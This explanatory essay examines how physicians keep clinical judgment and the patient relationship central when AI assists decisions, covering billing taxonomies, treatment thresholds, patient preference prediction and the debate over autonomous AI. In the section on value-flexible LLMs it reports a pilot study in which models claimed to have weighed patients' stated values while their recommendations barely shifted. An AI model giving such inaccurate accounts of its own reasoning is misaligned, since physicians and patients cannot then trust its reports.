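# Keeping Physicians' Judgment and the Patient Relationship Central When AI Assists Clinical Decisions

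## Medical judgment, the duty to the patient, and the kinds of clinical AI

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies patterns found in large data sets to patient care. Physicians use it to estimate the risk of complications, read scans, consider diagnoses and treatments, adjust drugs and write notes. Much of it is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Many newer tools use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions, take a patient's history or propose a diagnosis in ordinary language.

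The survey in the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) found that 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. They use it most often to summarize medical research and document care, so the figure is a poor measure of how many use it in decisions about patients. Medical associations hold that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it. How much physicians must do to follow that principle depends on what the software does and which part of their judgment it affects.

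### From a risk score to a drug pump

A 74-year-old woman with cancer and a weak heart is scheduled to have part of her colon removed. Days beforehand, software can use her record to estimate her risk of complications, including a sharp fall in blood pressure just after the anesthetic takes effect. She can ask a chatbot about the anesthetic. In the operating room, image-recognition software can mark the structures of her spine on an ultrasound screen while the anesthesiologist places an epidural, a fine tube that carries pain relief to the spinal nerves. Once she is unconscious, a monitor can warn of low blood pressure up to 15 minutes ahead, and a pump can automatically adjust the flow of propofol, the drug that keeps her asleep. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* (Duarte-Medrano, Nuño-Lámbarri and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on all of these uses. *Artificial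 Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), a position paper of the American College of Physicians (the US society for internal medicine), describes another use, in which audio software drafts a note from the conversation between doctor and patient.

The blood-pressure monitor gives a prediction in the form of a probability, and the anesthesiologist still has to find the cause and decide whether to treat it. Other software recommends a specific test, drug or technique. Duarte-Medrano and colleagues summarize a study by Çelik and colleagues in which the chatbot Gemini chose the same anesthetic method as human anesthesiologists for 68.5 percent of orthopedic patients. That figure measures only agreement, not who was right about the remaining third. A prediction can also come with a recommendation. In a trial by Wijnberge and colleagues with 60 surgical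 patients, an alert went off when the predicted risk of low blood pressure exceeded 85 percent, and the clinicians then followed a written protocol for finding and treating the cause.

The anesthesiologist delegates the task of adjusting the dose to the propofol pump. The anesthesiologist sets a target depth of anesthesia, and the pump measures the patient's state and adjusts the dose from minute to minute to hold that target. Engineers call a device that works this way a closed-loop system. The anesthesiologist steps in when something looks wrong.

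In this use, a chatbot's answers go straight to the patient. Yahagi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which some adults awaiting surgery asked ChatGPT about their anesthetic while others had the usual teaching from a nurse. Duarte-Medrano and colleagues judge the chatbot a useful complement to human care and note that it was occasionally inaccurate. A patient who reads a wrong answer at home may have no reason to doubt it, and no anesthesiologist is there to question it, as there is when a monitor gives a false alarm.

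Other clinicians act on a draft note once it becomes part of the record, so it can do harm even though it changes nothing in the patient's body directly. Hospitals therefore ask for sign-off, a clinician's formal approval of an AI-drafted note, plan or order before it takes effect.

### Assistive and autonomous AI

AI is assistive when a clinician must consider its output before anything happens to the patient. It is autonomous when it makes or carries out a clinical decision without a clinician's approval. Most systems lie somewhere between, and the best classification of these systems comes from medical billing. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* classifies software for the code set that US physicians and hospitals use to bill for their services. The appendix, which the association revised in May 2026, has three classes and divides the last into three levels.

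| Class | What the software produces | What is left to the physician | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score or conclusion of its own | Interpreting the output and reporting on it | Electrocardiogram analysis for risk of heart dysfunction |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category | Using it as one input among others | Estimate of blood flow through a narrowed heart artery |
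| Autonomous, Level I | A definite diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Accepting or rejecting it | Automated reading of retinal images |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Stopping it in time, for instance after an alert | |
| Autonomous, Level III | A treatment or test that the software itself starts | Reviewing results and intervening | A closed-loop drug pump would fit |

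The examples in the first three rows are existing billing codes listed in the National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*.

The billing labels do not match ordinary usage. A Level I tool counts as autonomous for billing, but it is assistive in the ordinary sense because nothing happens to the patient until a physician accepts its recommendation. Level II is harder to classify. The physician has a chance to stop the action, but if the alert appears while the anesthesiologist is busy with a difficult airway, a lack of response counts as approval. Whether the propofol pump is autonomous depends on which decision is meant, since the anesthesiologist approved the target but not the individual doses.

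According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel revised its AI taxonomy partly because physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves and when it could stand alone. The code set had one AI code when the taxonomy came before the panel in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43. The association has also proposed a way for hospitals to bill for analyses that no physician performs. The National Law Review cautions that an "autonomous" billing class does not release a hospital from laws that require human oversight.

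### The parts of clinical judgment

Suppose the patient's blood pressure falls an hour into the operation. The anesthesiologist first needs to diagnose the cause. The patient may be bleeding, the propofol dose may be too high, the epidural may have widened her blood vessels, or her heart may be failing. The anesthesiologist then has to decide what to do about it. Decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up are called management reasoning, as distinct from diagnosis. Extra fluid helps a patient who is bleeding but can overload a weak heart. Two good anesthesiologists can agree on the cause and still treat it differently, because they weigh those risks differently or because one expects the surgeon to stop the bleeding sooner.

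Other choices depend on what the patient wants. An epidural usually relieves pain well after abdominal surgery but carries a small risk of nerve damage. Opioids avoid that risk but can leave an older patient nauseated or confused. Records of earlier patients can supply the odds of each outcome, but this woman has to tell someone how much she would mind each one. Finally, somebody has to answer for the result to her or her family and, if necessary, to the hospital or a court.

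The American Medical Association's August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, describes judgment in similar terms. AI can generate information, identify patterns and support decisions. Physicians integrate the evidence, deal with uncertainty, balance competing risks, fit the decision to the patient's circumstances and goals, and remain accountable for it.

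That split works well for a prediction but less well for a recommendation, because a proposal for an epidural already depends on a tradeoff between risks and an assumption about what the patient would prefer. Daneshvar and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a system leaves out a clinically suitable option because of its cost. A physician who reviews the list can reject any item on it but may never think of the missing one.

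### What an anesthesiologist owes the patient

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Principles for the Ethical Practice of Anesthesiology* (2003, last amended October 2025) set out duties that apply whatever equipment is used. The relationship with the patient involves personal interaction, putting the patient's interests first, faithful care and truthfulness. Anesthesiologists should evaluate the patient before the anesthetic and should "personally provide or participate in the process of informed decision-making", especially over the choice of technique. They should tell the patient if other physicians, trainees or nonphysician providers are likely to take part. They should also describe their own level of involvement honestly, which the society calls an essential element of informed consent. The principles describe anesthetized patients as particularly vulnerable. Because these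 patients cannot object while unconscious, the conversation beforehand is especially important.

The text does not mention AI, but some of its duties extend easily to the use of software. A chatbot may explain the difference between an epidural and opioids, but the anesthesiologist must still take a personal part in the choice. An anesthesiologist who expects a pump to do most of the dosing would find it hard to describe the care honestly without mentioning the pump.

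It is less clear whether the duty to name other participants applies to AI. The principles list people, and an anesthesiologist could fairly regard a warning algorithm as equipment, like the ventilator, which is not named to the patient. It is similarly unclear whether the duty to supervise covers AI. Anesthesiologists who work with trainees or nonphysician providers should stay personally and continuously available and be able to take part in the most demanding parts of the anesthetic. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' separate statement on the anesthesia care team allows a physician anesthesiologist to delegate tasks to qualified members, but the physician keeps overall responsibility for the team's actions and the patient's safety.

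This rule assigns responsibility sensibly when applied to software, but the comparison with a colleague is weaker than it looks. A nurse anesthetist monitoring the propofol can also notice that the patient's skin has turned blotchy and call for help, while a pump responds only to the signals its makers built it to measure. A physician may therefore need to pay closer attention when delegating a task to a machine than when delegating it to a person. The society's rules were written for people and do not address this difference.

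### What the professional bodies mean by "supplement"

The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Daneshvar and colleagues, writing for the American College of Physicians, adopt it for clinical decisions because it emphasizes a design meant to enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. The College's first recommendation is that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions.

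Its argument for this does not depend on physicians being more accurate than AI tools, which the paper grants may outperform clinicians in some instances. It warns that incomplete or flawed data produce flawed outputs, which can mislead a physician with dangerous results, so the physician's training and observations of the patient must stay central. The physician serves partly as a check on the AI, but the paper also describes how unreliable that check can be. People tend toward automation bias, accepting automated advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The paper reports that experts are as prone to this as beginners and that training does little to prevent it. If so, requiring a physician's approval protects patients only where working conditions help the physician notice errors. The College asks for some of these conditions, including that physicians know where AI-generated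 information enters their work and can overrule its defaults.

The American Medical Association's August framework, which it developed with the Digital Medicine Society, takes a broader view of the physician's role. It names five enduring responsibilities:

1. Preserve trust through human connection, which covers empathy, communication and shared decision-making.
2. Demonstrate and promote clinical judgment.
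3. Lead the evolution of medical practice, including the choice of which work stays with physicians and which can pass to other staff, patients or technology.
4. Steward the responsible use of technology, and intervene when it fails an individual patient.
5. Advance the profession, in part by preserving the independent expertise that oversight requires.

The framework expects tasks to shift: "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." But it does not list the decisions that must stay with a physician. It also asserts, without evidence, that patients will continue to rely on physicians for synthesis, discernment and accountability that technology alone cannot provide. The point about accountability is fair as a matter of law and institutions, but experiments are needed to determine whether software can synthesize evidence.

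The association's more specific statements changed within a few months. At the 2026 annual meeting, its delegates resolved that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In October the association published guidance for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps toward a goal by themselves. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the guidance's central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Hospitals are to ask what function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can do so, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. The oversight may be human or institutional, so a quarterly audit by a hospital committee might suffice for some tasks, with no physician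 approving each decision. The guidance is not binding, but unlike the delegates' resolution, it allows physician approval to be relaxed as evidence accumulates.

Anesthesiology bodies have focused on who should lead. The European Society of Regional Anaesthesia and Pain Therapy's *ESRA AI Working Group Position Statement* (2026) calls for clinical leadership in AI for regional anesthesia, pain medicine and bedside ultrasound, and describes AI's value in acquiring and interpreting ultrasound images as proven. *Strengthening discovery and application of artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* (Lonsdale, Burns and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of an Anesthesia Research Council expert group, which made recommendations to policymakers, researchers, developers and the clinicians who use the tools. Duarte-Medrano and colleagues argue for hybrid care, in which a physician and an AI system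 both contribute to the same decision and the anesthesiologist is responsible for contextual understanding and ethical reasoning.

This view is now contested. An August 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, argued that AI alone is likely to give better care on cognitive tasks than physicians with or without AI. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied in an interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine.

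## Which parts of a decision depend on the patient's values

Performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine, as John Whyte has remarked. A test or a prediction gives the probability that something is wrong. Whether to treat also depends on how much good the treatment would do, how much harm it might cause, and how much this patient minds that harm.

### The treatment threshold

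Suppose software reports a 30 percent probability that a patient has a deep infection. The only suitable antibiotic can damage hearing, and no further test is available. If the infection is there, the drug does more good than harm. If not, the patient risks some hearing for nothing. Let p be the probability of infection, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating a patient who does not. Treating is the better choice when

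p × B > (1 − p) × H

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) > H, so treatment is worthwhile once p exceeds

p* = H / (H + B)

This is the treatment threshold, the probability above which treating is better than not treating for a given patient. The model goes back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), an equivalent form that shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. A patient therefore only has to say how bad losing some hearing would be compared with leaving an infection untreated.

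Two patients can understand the same prediction correctly and still need different decisions because they weigh benefit and harm differently. Suppose a retired bookkeeper gives a drug's benefit four times the weight of its harm. The risk above which he should take the drug is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent, so he should take it if his risk is 30 percent. A violinist of the same age, with the same test results, gives benefit and harm equal weight. Her threshold is 50 percent, so she should not take it.

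Patients can discuss the ratio without algebra as the number of needless treatments they would accept for each necessary one. If ten patients with a 30 percent risk all took the drug, seven would take it without needing it, or about 2.3 for each patient who has the infection. The bookkeeper would accept up to four needless treatments for each necessary one, and the violinist only one.

More accurate software would not necessarily make the two agree. If it revised the estimate to 35 percent, both would decide as before. They would agree only if the estimate fell below 20 percent or rose above 50. When a further test is available, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Both thresholds depend on the benefits and risks of treatment, so the decision to test also depends on the patient's values.

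Much clinical AI predicts events that have not happened yet, such as a blood clot after surgery. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the usual formula can then count the same event twice, once as the disease and once as the damage the disease does. Their alternative takes the patient's underlying condition as certain and asks how high the risk of the event must be before prevention is worthwhile:

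threshold = (relative badness of the treatment's harm × risk of that harm) / proportion of events prevented

Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80 percent of clots and causes serious bleeding in 4 percent of patients. A patient who considers serious bleeding as bad as a clot should take it if their risk of a clot without the drug exceeds 5 percent. For a patient who considers bleeding twice as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. If the predicted risk is 7 percent, the first patient should take the drug and the second should not, even if the prediction is accurate.

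Physicians rarely use the threshold model. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that its results often look implausible compared with what physicians do, and that people often don't make choices the way the underlying theory of rational choice requires. The figures for harm and effectiveness also come from groups of patients in trials, because nobody can know them in advance for one person. But a physician who ignores the formula still trades benefit against harm. Treating a patient who has a 30 percent chance of disease makes sense only if the benefit is at least 2.3 times the harm.

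### Values hidden in a recommendation

That tradeoff is harder to notice when software outputs only "treat". Someone set the cutoff, perhaps a developer who wanted few missed infections or a hospital that wanted few alarms. The output looks like a medical finding to the violinist's physician, but it already includes a judgment about how much hearing matters, made by someone who doesn't know the violinist.

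If the developer publishes the cutoff, readers can at least work out what values it implies. Wijnberge and colleagues' blood-pressure trial used a cutoff of 85 percent. If that were a treatment threshold, it would imply that needless treatment is 5.7 times as bad as timely treatment is good, which seems strange for something as ordinary as extra fluid. The cutoff makes more sense as a way to limit false alarms. That is a reasonable aim, but it concerns the anesthesiologist's attention and has little to do with what the patient wants.

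Philosophers debated this problem using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. Rosalind McDougall argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that such systems risk disregarding the patient's values and wishes. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" AI, in which the patient's values shape the ranking from the start instead of being considered only after the list is finished. Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks what large data sets could do for personalized medicine, and fails to separate evidence-based advice from decision-making. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, later placed the exchange among wider worries about responsibility, fairness and transparency in clinical decision support.

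Di Nucci is right that advice is not a decision, since an oncologist and a patient could always choose the third treatment on Watson's list. But the way a physician presents the options can influence the patient, even though the patient has the final say, as Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* In their example, a system bases its suggested care pathway partly on hospital costs. A physician who accepts the suggestion uncritically passes on the hospital's priorities as medical advice. The point about personalized medicine is weaker. Larger data sets can improve the estimate of the violinist's risk of hearing loss, but they do not show how much she would mind it unless they can also be used to predict her preferences.

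For physician and patient to set B and H themselves, the software would have to show them:

- the probability, with a range where the data are thin;
- the outcomes it treats as benefits and harms, and how often each happens to similar patients;
- the threshold now in force, and a way to change it;
- any options it left out, and whether cost was the reason.

It would also need a sensible default, because some patients have no settled view and others would rather not give one.

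An LLM usually has no explicit cutoff, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Either choice compromised at least one of four values: respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's good, avoidance of harm, and fairness. An LLM drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Twelve LLMs then answered each case ten times, and 25 physicians answered each case once. The researchers used the pattern of choices to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave to each value.

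The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians. This comparison is slightly unfair, because a physician who answered ten times might have been just as consistent. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. Patients who see different physicians encounter different priorities and can seek a second opinion, but the researchers worry that if all those physicians consult the same model, a second opinion may repeat the first.

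A value-flexible LLM would change its advice appropriately on learning what the patient wants. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four LLMs on one oncology case and one cardiology case, adding statements of patient preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. In every trial with such a statement, the model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values, but its recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, on a 1-to-5 scale of aggressiveness. When a preference implied more or less aggressive care, DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in that direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5 percent of the time. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make it more responsive to them. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on the aggressiveness scale, and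 Claude 4.5 Sonnet's averaged 2.0.

This was a small pilot in which the models scored their own advice, and nobody established how much the advice should have changed. Still, when a model acknowledges the patient's wishes, a physician should not take that as evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation.

The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a plan, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard, to label clinical AI tools with the priorities built into them. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a label would record how a system behaves on a library of test cases, and could show that its choices match those of most insurers rather than those of most patients. This would help a hospital choose a product, but would be less useful to the violinist, whose priorities may differ from those of most patients.

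### Owning the decision

Even when a patient's values are clear, someone has to act on them and live with the decision. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that this is the physician's lasting role. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that they accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks. Their argument is about management reasoning, which they say has no single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the populations that researchers studied, and many patients differ from those populations because of other illnesses, social circumstances or different goals. Good care therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must be accountable for that choice.

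Parsons and Rodman describe the physician's task as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They add that this ownership is real only if the physician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome.

In an essay republished by NDTV, Parsons describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. In a study of more than 82,000 men, fewer than 3 in 100 died of early-stage prostate cancer within 15 years whether they chose treatment or monitoring, although the cancer spread about twice as often under monitoring. One man cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated and chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure and once watched a friend come out of radiation diminished, and his doctor recommends monitoring. The first man's choice depends on his values, while the decision for the second is partly medical,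 because heart failure limits how much he could gain from cancer treatment. Software could get that part of what the doctor knows from his medical record.

Parsons and Rodman also claim that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is plausible, but having a stake can also make decisions worse. Physicians sometimes practice defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from blame.

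In the threshold formula, B and H are both 1 for the violinist, so her own threshold is 50 percent. Suppose her physician dreads blame for a missed infection, which adds 3 to the physician's benefit from treating, but expects no blame for a known side effect. The physician's threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the risk of infection is 30 percent, the physician treats, even though the patient's values favor not treating. Fear of blame can also lead physicians to withhold treatment, as when a surgeon whose patient deaths are publicly reported turns away a high-risk patient who would have accepted the odds.

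A physician's stake in the outcome improves decisions when the physician's losses rise and fall with the patient's. Parsons and Rodman mention the wish to preserve a relationship with a patient the physician will see again, which comes closer to meeting this condition than fear of a lawsuit does. That wish is weaker in anesthesia, where physician and patient may meet only on the day of surgery. Software has no fear of blame, but the company or hospital that sets its cutoff may gain from more treatment or from less.

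Accountability matters for reasons beyond incentives. A patient who loses some hearing deserves an explanation from someone who understood the choice and took part in it, regardless of legal liability and even if the software's recommendations were better on average. This does not require a physician to make every choice afresh, because a physician could also answer for a considered decision to follow the software in a certain kind of case.

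### Asking patients and predicting their answers

Parsons writes that AI lacks information about which tradeoffs a patient would accept. But software could collect that information before an appointment. The violinist could enter how many needless treatments she would accept for each necessary one, and the physician could check the answer with her.

Simple methods may be enough to capture what a patient values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) surveyed community members about competing goals in transplant policy, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. A weighted sum of each person's priorities predicted their choices at least as well as LLMs that were also given their written explanations. But the survey was about public policy, and people may find it harder to weigh risks to themselves.

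Predicting preferences matters most when patients cannot state them. A relative or friend, known as a surrogate, usually tries to decide as the patient would have. According to Howard et al., surrogates in studies with hypothetical scenarios correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a treatment 54 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion, then estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely want.

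Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning patient preference predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency effort to restart the heart and breathing. Its accuracy reached 70.6 percent, and all three models the researchers trained did better than the participants' own partners. That is an advance on surrogates, but the predictions were still wrong for about three people in ten, even though they covered only one question.

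A program can also be accurate without knowing much about the individual. If 70 percent of people want CPR, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 70 percent of the time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines this problem in LLMs that stand in for survey participants, comparing their accuracy with how accurately people reproduced their own earlier answers. The LLM reached 89.0 percent of that level, but predicting the average answer to each question reached 92.6 percent. A preference predictor for medicine has to beat the same baseline, above all for patients with unusual priorities, like the violinist.

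Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose predicting a patient's preferences with an LLM trained on that patient's own data. This would answer the objection that predictions from group characteristics fail to respect the patient as an individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the same objection to group predictors but, as its title suggests, also rejects personalized ones. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which an LLM personalized with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 percent accuracy. The finding on average answers raises the question of how much of that accuracy came from information about the individual.

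Earp and colleagues concede that such a system is hard to check, because an incapacitated patient cannot confirm the prediction and one who recovers may no longer want the same things. They suggest testing it with hypothetical scenarios on people who can still answer. Even a correct prediction can become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

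Medical records can also misrepresent what patients want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and links this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A predictor trained on those orders could mistake a fear that doctors will withhold care for a wish for every possible treatment.

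The most defensible use of the software is to draft an advance directive, a written statement of wishes about future care, while the patient can still read it, correct it and decide what the final version says. Commentators suggested this use to Earp and colleagues.

### A do-not-resuscitate order in the operating room

Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff do not attempt CPR if the patient's heart or breathing stops. If an 81-year-old man with severe lung disease has such an order and breaks his hip, surgery would ease his pain and might let him walk again, but it would make the order hard to interpret. Anesthetic drugs often suppress breathing and lower blood pressure, and anesthesiologists routinely respond with a breathing tube, a ventilator and drugs that raise blood pressure. On a ward, staff might regard the same measures as resuscitation.

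The order is also a conclusion he drew from his values and a probability. Suppose he gives equal weight to the benefit of returning to life at home and the harm of surviving with brain damage or dependent on a ventilator. He would then want CPR only if the chance of returning home were above 50 percent. On the ward, his heart would most likely stop because his lungs had failed, and that chance might be 10 percent, so he refuses CPR. In the operating room, the cause may be a drug reaction that the anesthesiologist sees at once and can reverse. If that raises the chance to 60 percent, the same values favor CPR. The percentages are only illustrative, but a predictor could in this way be right about his wishes on the ward and still mislead the surgical team.

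The anesthesiologist therefore has to learn why he wanted the order, and to do so before surgery while he can still explain. He may fear pain, a long stay on a ventilator, or the loss of his independence. Their conversation needs to settle:

- whether he wants the operation at all, and whether a spinal anesthetic, which may avoid the breathing tube, would suit him better;
- which measures he accepts, from blood-pressure drugs and a breathing tube to electric shocks and chest compressions;
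- whether his answer depends on the cause, so that the team would reverse a drug reaction but not fight a failing heart;
- how long he would accept a ventilator after surgery;
- when the original order takes effect again, and who speaks for him until he wakes.

The patient can suspend the order for the operation, keep it but list the procedures he accepts, or describe the outcomes he wants and let the anesthesiologist judge. The last option is the most flexible but requires the most judgment from the anesthesiologist, who may have seconds to decide whether an emergency is the kind the patient had in mind. Software could improve the estimate of p. If the patient arrived too confused to talk, a preference predictor could add to what his daughter remembers of his wishes. The anesthesiologist should record the patient's decision and tell the surgeon, the nurses and the recovery staff before the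 anesthetic begins.

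## Whether a physician with AI does better than either alone

A patient's values can settle how much risk is worth treating, but a physician or an AI system still has to estimate the risk. Those estimates can be right or wrong, so researchers can measure whether a physician, an AI system or the two together make them best. Specialists in medical computing have long expected the pair to do best, an expectation they call the fundamental theorem of informatics. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a summary in a BMJ journal, concludes that recent results contradict it. In some experiments, LLMs alone did better on complex medical reasoning than physicians assisted by the same LLMs.

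### The case against physician oversight

The *JAMA* viewpoint of August 2026 builds on results like these. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, both of the University of Pennsylvania, and the businessmen Neal and Vinod Khosla. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

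1. eliciting medically relevant information;
2. establishing a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings;
3. choosing diagnostic tests;
4. prescribing treatment that follows guidelines;
5. managing chronic diseases.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several studies comparing AI with physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges approved of how Google's conversational system AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for physicians. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, but those physicians had to work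 without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

One of the cited studies, a 2023 randomized trial, involved real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin toward a target is a narrow task, and some of the advantage may come from the software being available every day.

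Even if AI is better than physicians at all five tasks, physician oversight might do no harm. The argument against oversight therefore also depends on the claim that where AI alone consistently beats people alone, it also beats people and AI together. This claim is based on pooled experiments and has two proposed explanations. People tend to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment, and this algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. Physicians may also lose skill as they rely on AI. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel: 'We're going to have autonomous clinical AI'* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a physician who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

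In chess, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and programs. Chess is an imperfect precedent for medicine, because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI may lack something the physician knows about the patient that nobody has entered in the record.

The authors forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Two of them could profit if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI. The viewpoint depends on the authors' own reading of the literature since January 2024, so readers have reason to check how they weighed the evidence. The authors do list serious caveats: most of the evidence comes from simulations,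 LLMs still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and a few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with atypical features.

### The replies

John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Owens that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. His question concerns what patients would accept today, and their answer might change if AI proved safer. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports his broader reply that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, which is a stronger objection. Treatment that follows guidelines is one of the five tasks, but no guideline can settle whether the violinist should risk her hearing.

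Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the evidence favoring AI. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* points out that hospitals have spent decades trying to improve quality by measuring processes, such as whether staff follow a guideline. Some of those measures turned out to track better outcomes, but hospitals widely adopted others on weak evidence. Most studies that favor AI also measure processes, often with simulated patients. Ranji wants comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly wrote that the superiority of AI "remains unproven". In the interview with Southwick, Emanuel agreed that more real-world tests are needed and blamed their scarcity on the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules.

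Robert Wachter, also of UCSF, had made the opposing forecast before the viewpoint appeared. His book *A Giant Leap* predicts that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He told KevinMD (2026) that AI can replicate much of what doctors thought only they could do. But he also sees a problem with oversight. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes him on a worry raised by the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello that a physician may learn to trust a system that was right the last 20 times, then take the blame when it fails. Wachter's forecast for physicians aided by AI holds only if they catch enough of those failures to justify their involvement.

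### When review helps

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. A physician reviews every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share o of the right ones. The corrections raise accuracy by e × c, and the mistaken overrides lower it by (1 − e) × o, so

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × o

Whether a physician improves on the AI's accuracy can depend on a small difference in how often the physician overturns its right answers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 100 wrong. The physician corrects 40 of those errors but also overturns 5 percent of the 900 right answers, or 45, so accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 percent. If the physician corrected the same 40 errors but overturned only 2 percent of the right answers, or 18, accuracy would rise to 92.2 percent.

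Review therefore raises accuracy only when

c / o > (1 − e) / e

If the AI's error rate is 10 percent, review does more good than harm only if the physician is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed 99 at an error rate of 1 percent, and 999 at Emanuel's 0.1 percent. The viewpoint is at least right that if the physician's chances of overturning wrong and right answers stay the same while AI improves, review will eventually do more harm than good.

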